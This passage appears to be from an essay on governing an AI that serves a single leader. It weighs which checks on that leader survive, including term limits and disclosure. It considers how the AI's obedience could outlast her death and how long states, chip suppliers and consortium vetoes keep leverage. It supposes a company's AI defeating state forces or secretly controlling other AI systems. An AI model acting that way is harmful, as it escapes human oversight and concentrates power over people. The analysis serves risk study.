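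Rules for choosing a leader would survive best, because they take effect before the leader has control of the AI. Disclosure could survive too if the system automatically sent its records to people outside the leader's control, but those people would still need some way to act on them. A fixed term would end a leader's control only if the AI stopped obeying her the day the term ended.

A leader's control over an AI might outlast her death. The leaders in Jones and Olken's data lost all control when they died, and their successors could change course at once. An AI trained to serve one person could keep following her instructions after she died, or obey an heir she had named, unless its developers had trained it to obey whoever held the office.

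The outside checks would last for different lengths of time. A state could restrain a company until the company's AI could defeat the state's forces or secretly control the AI those forces used. Foreign chip suppliers would have leverage until the project could make its own chips. Inside a consortium, the strength of each member's veto would depend on what that member physically held. For example, a prime minister whose country ran and guarded half the data centres could still shut them down if the staff ignored her vote.
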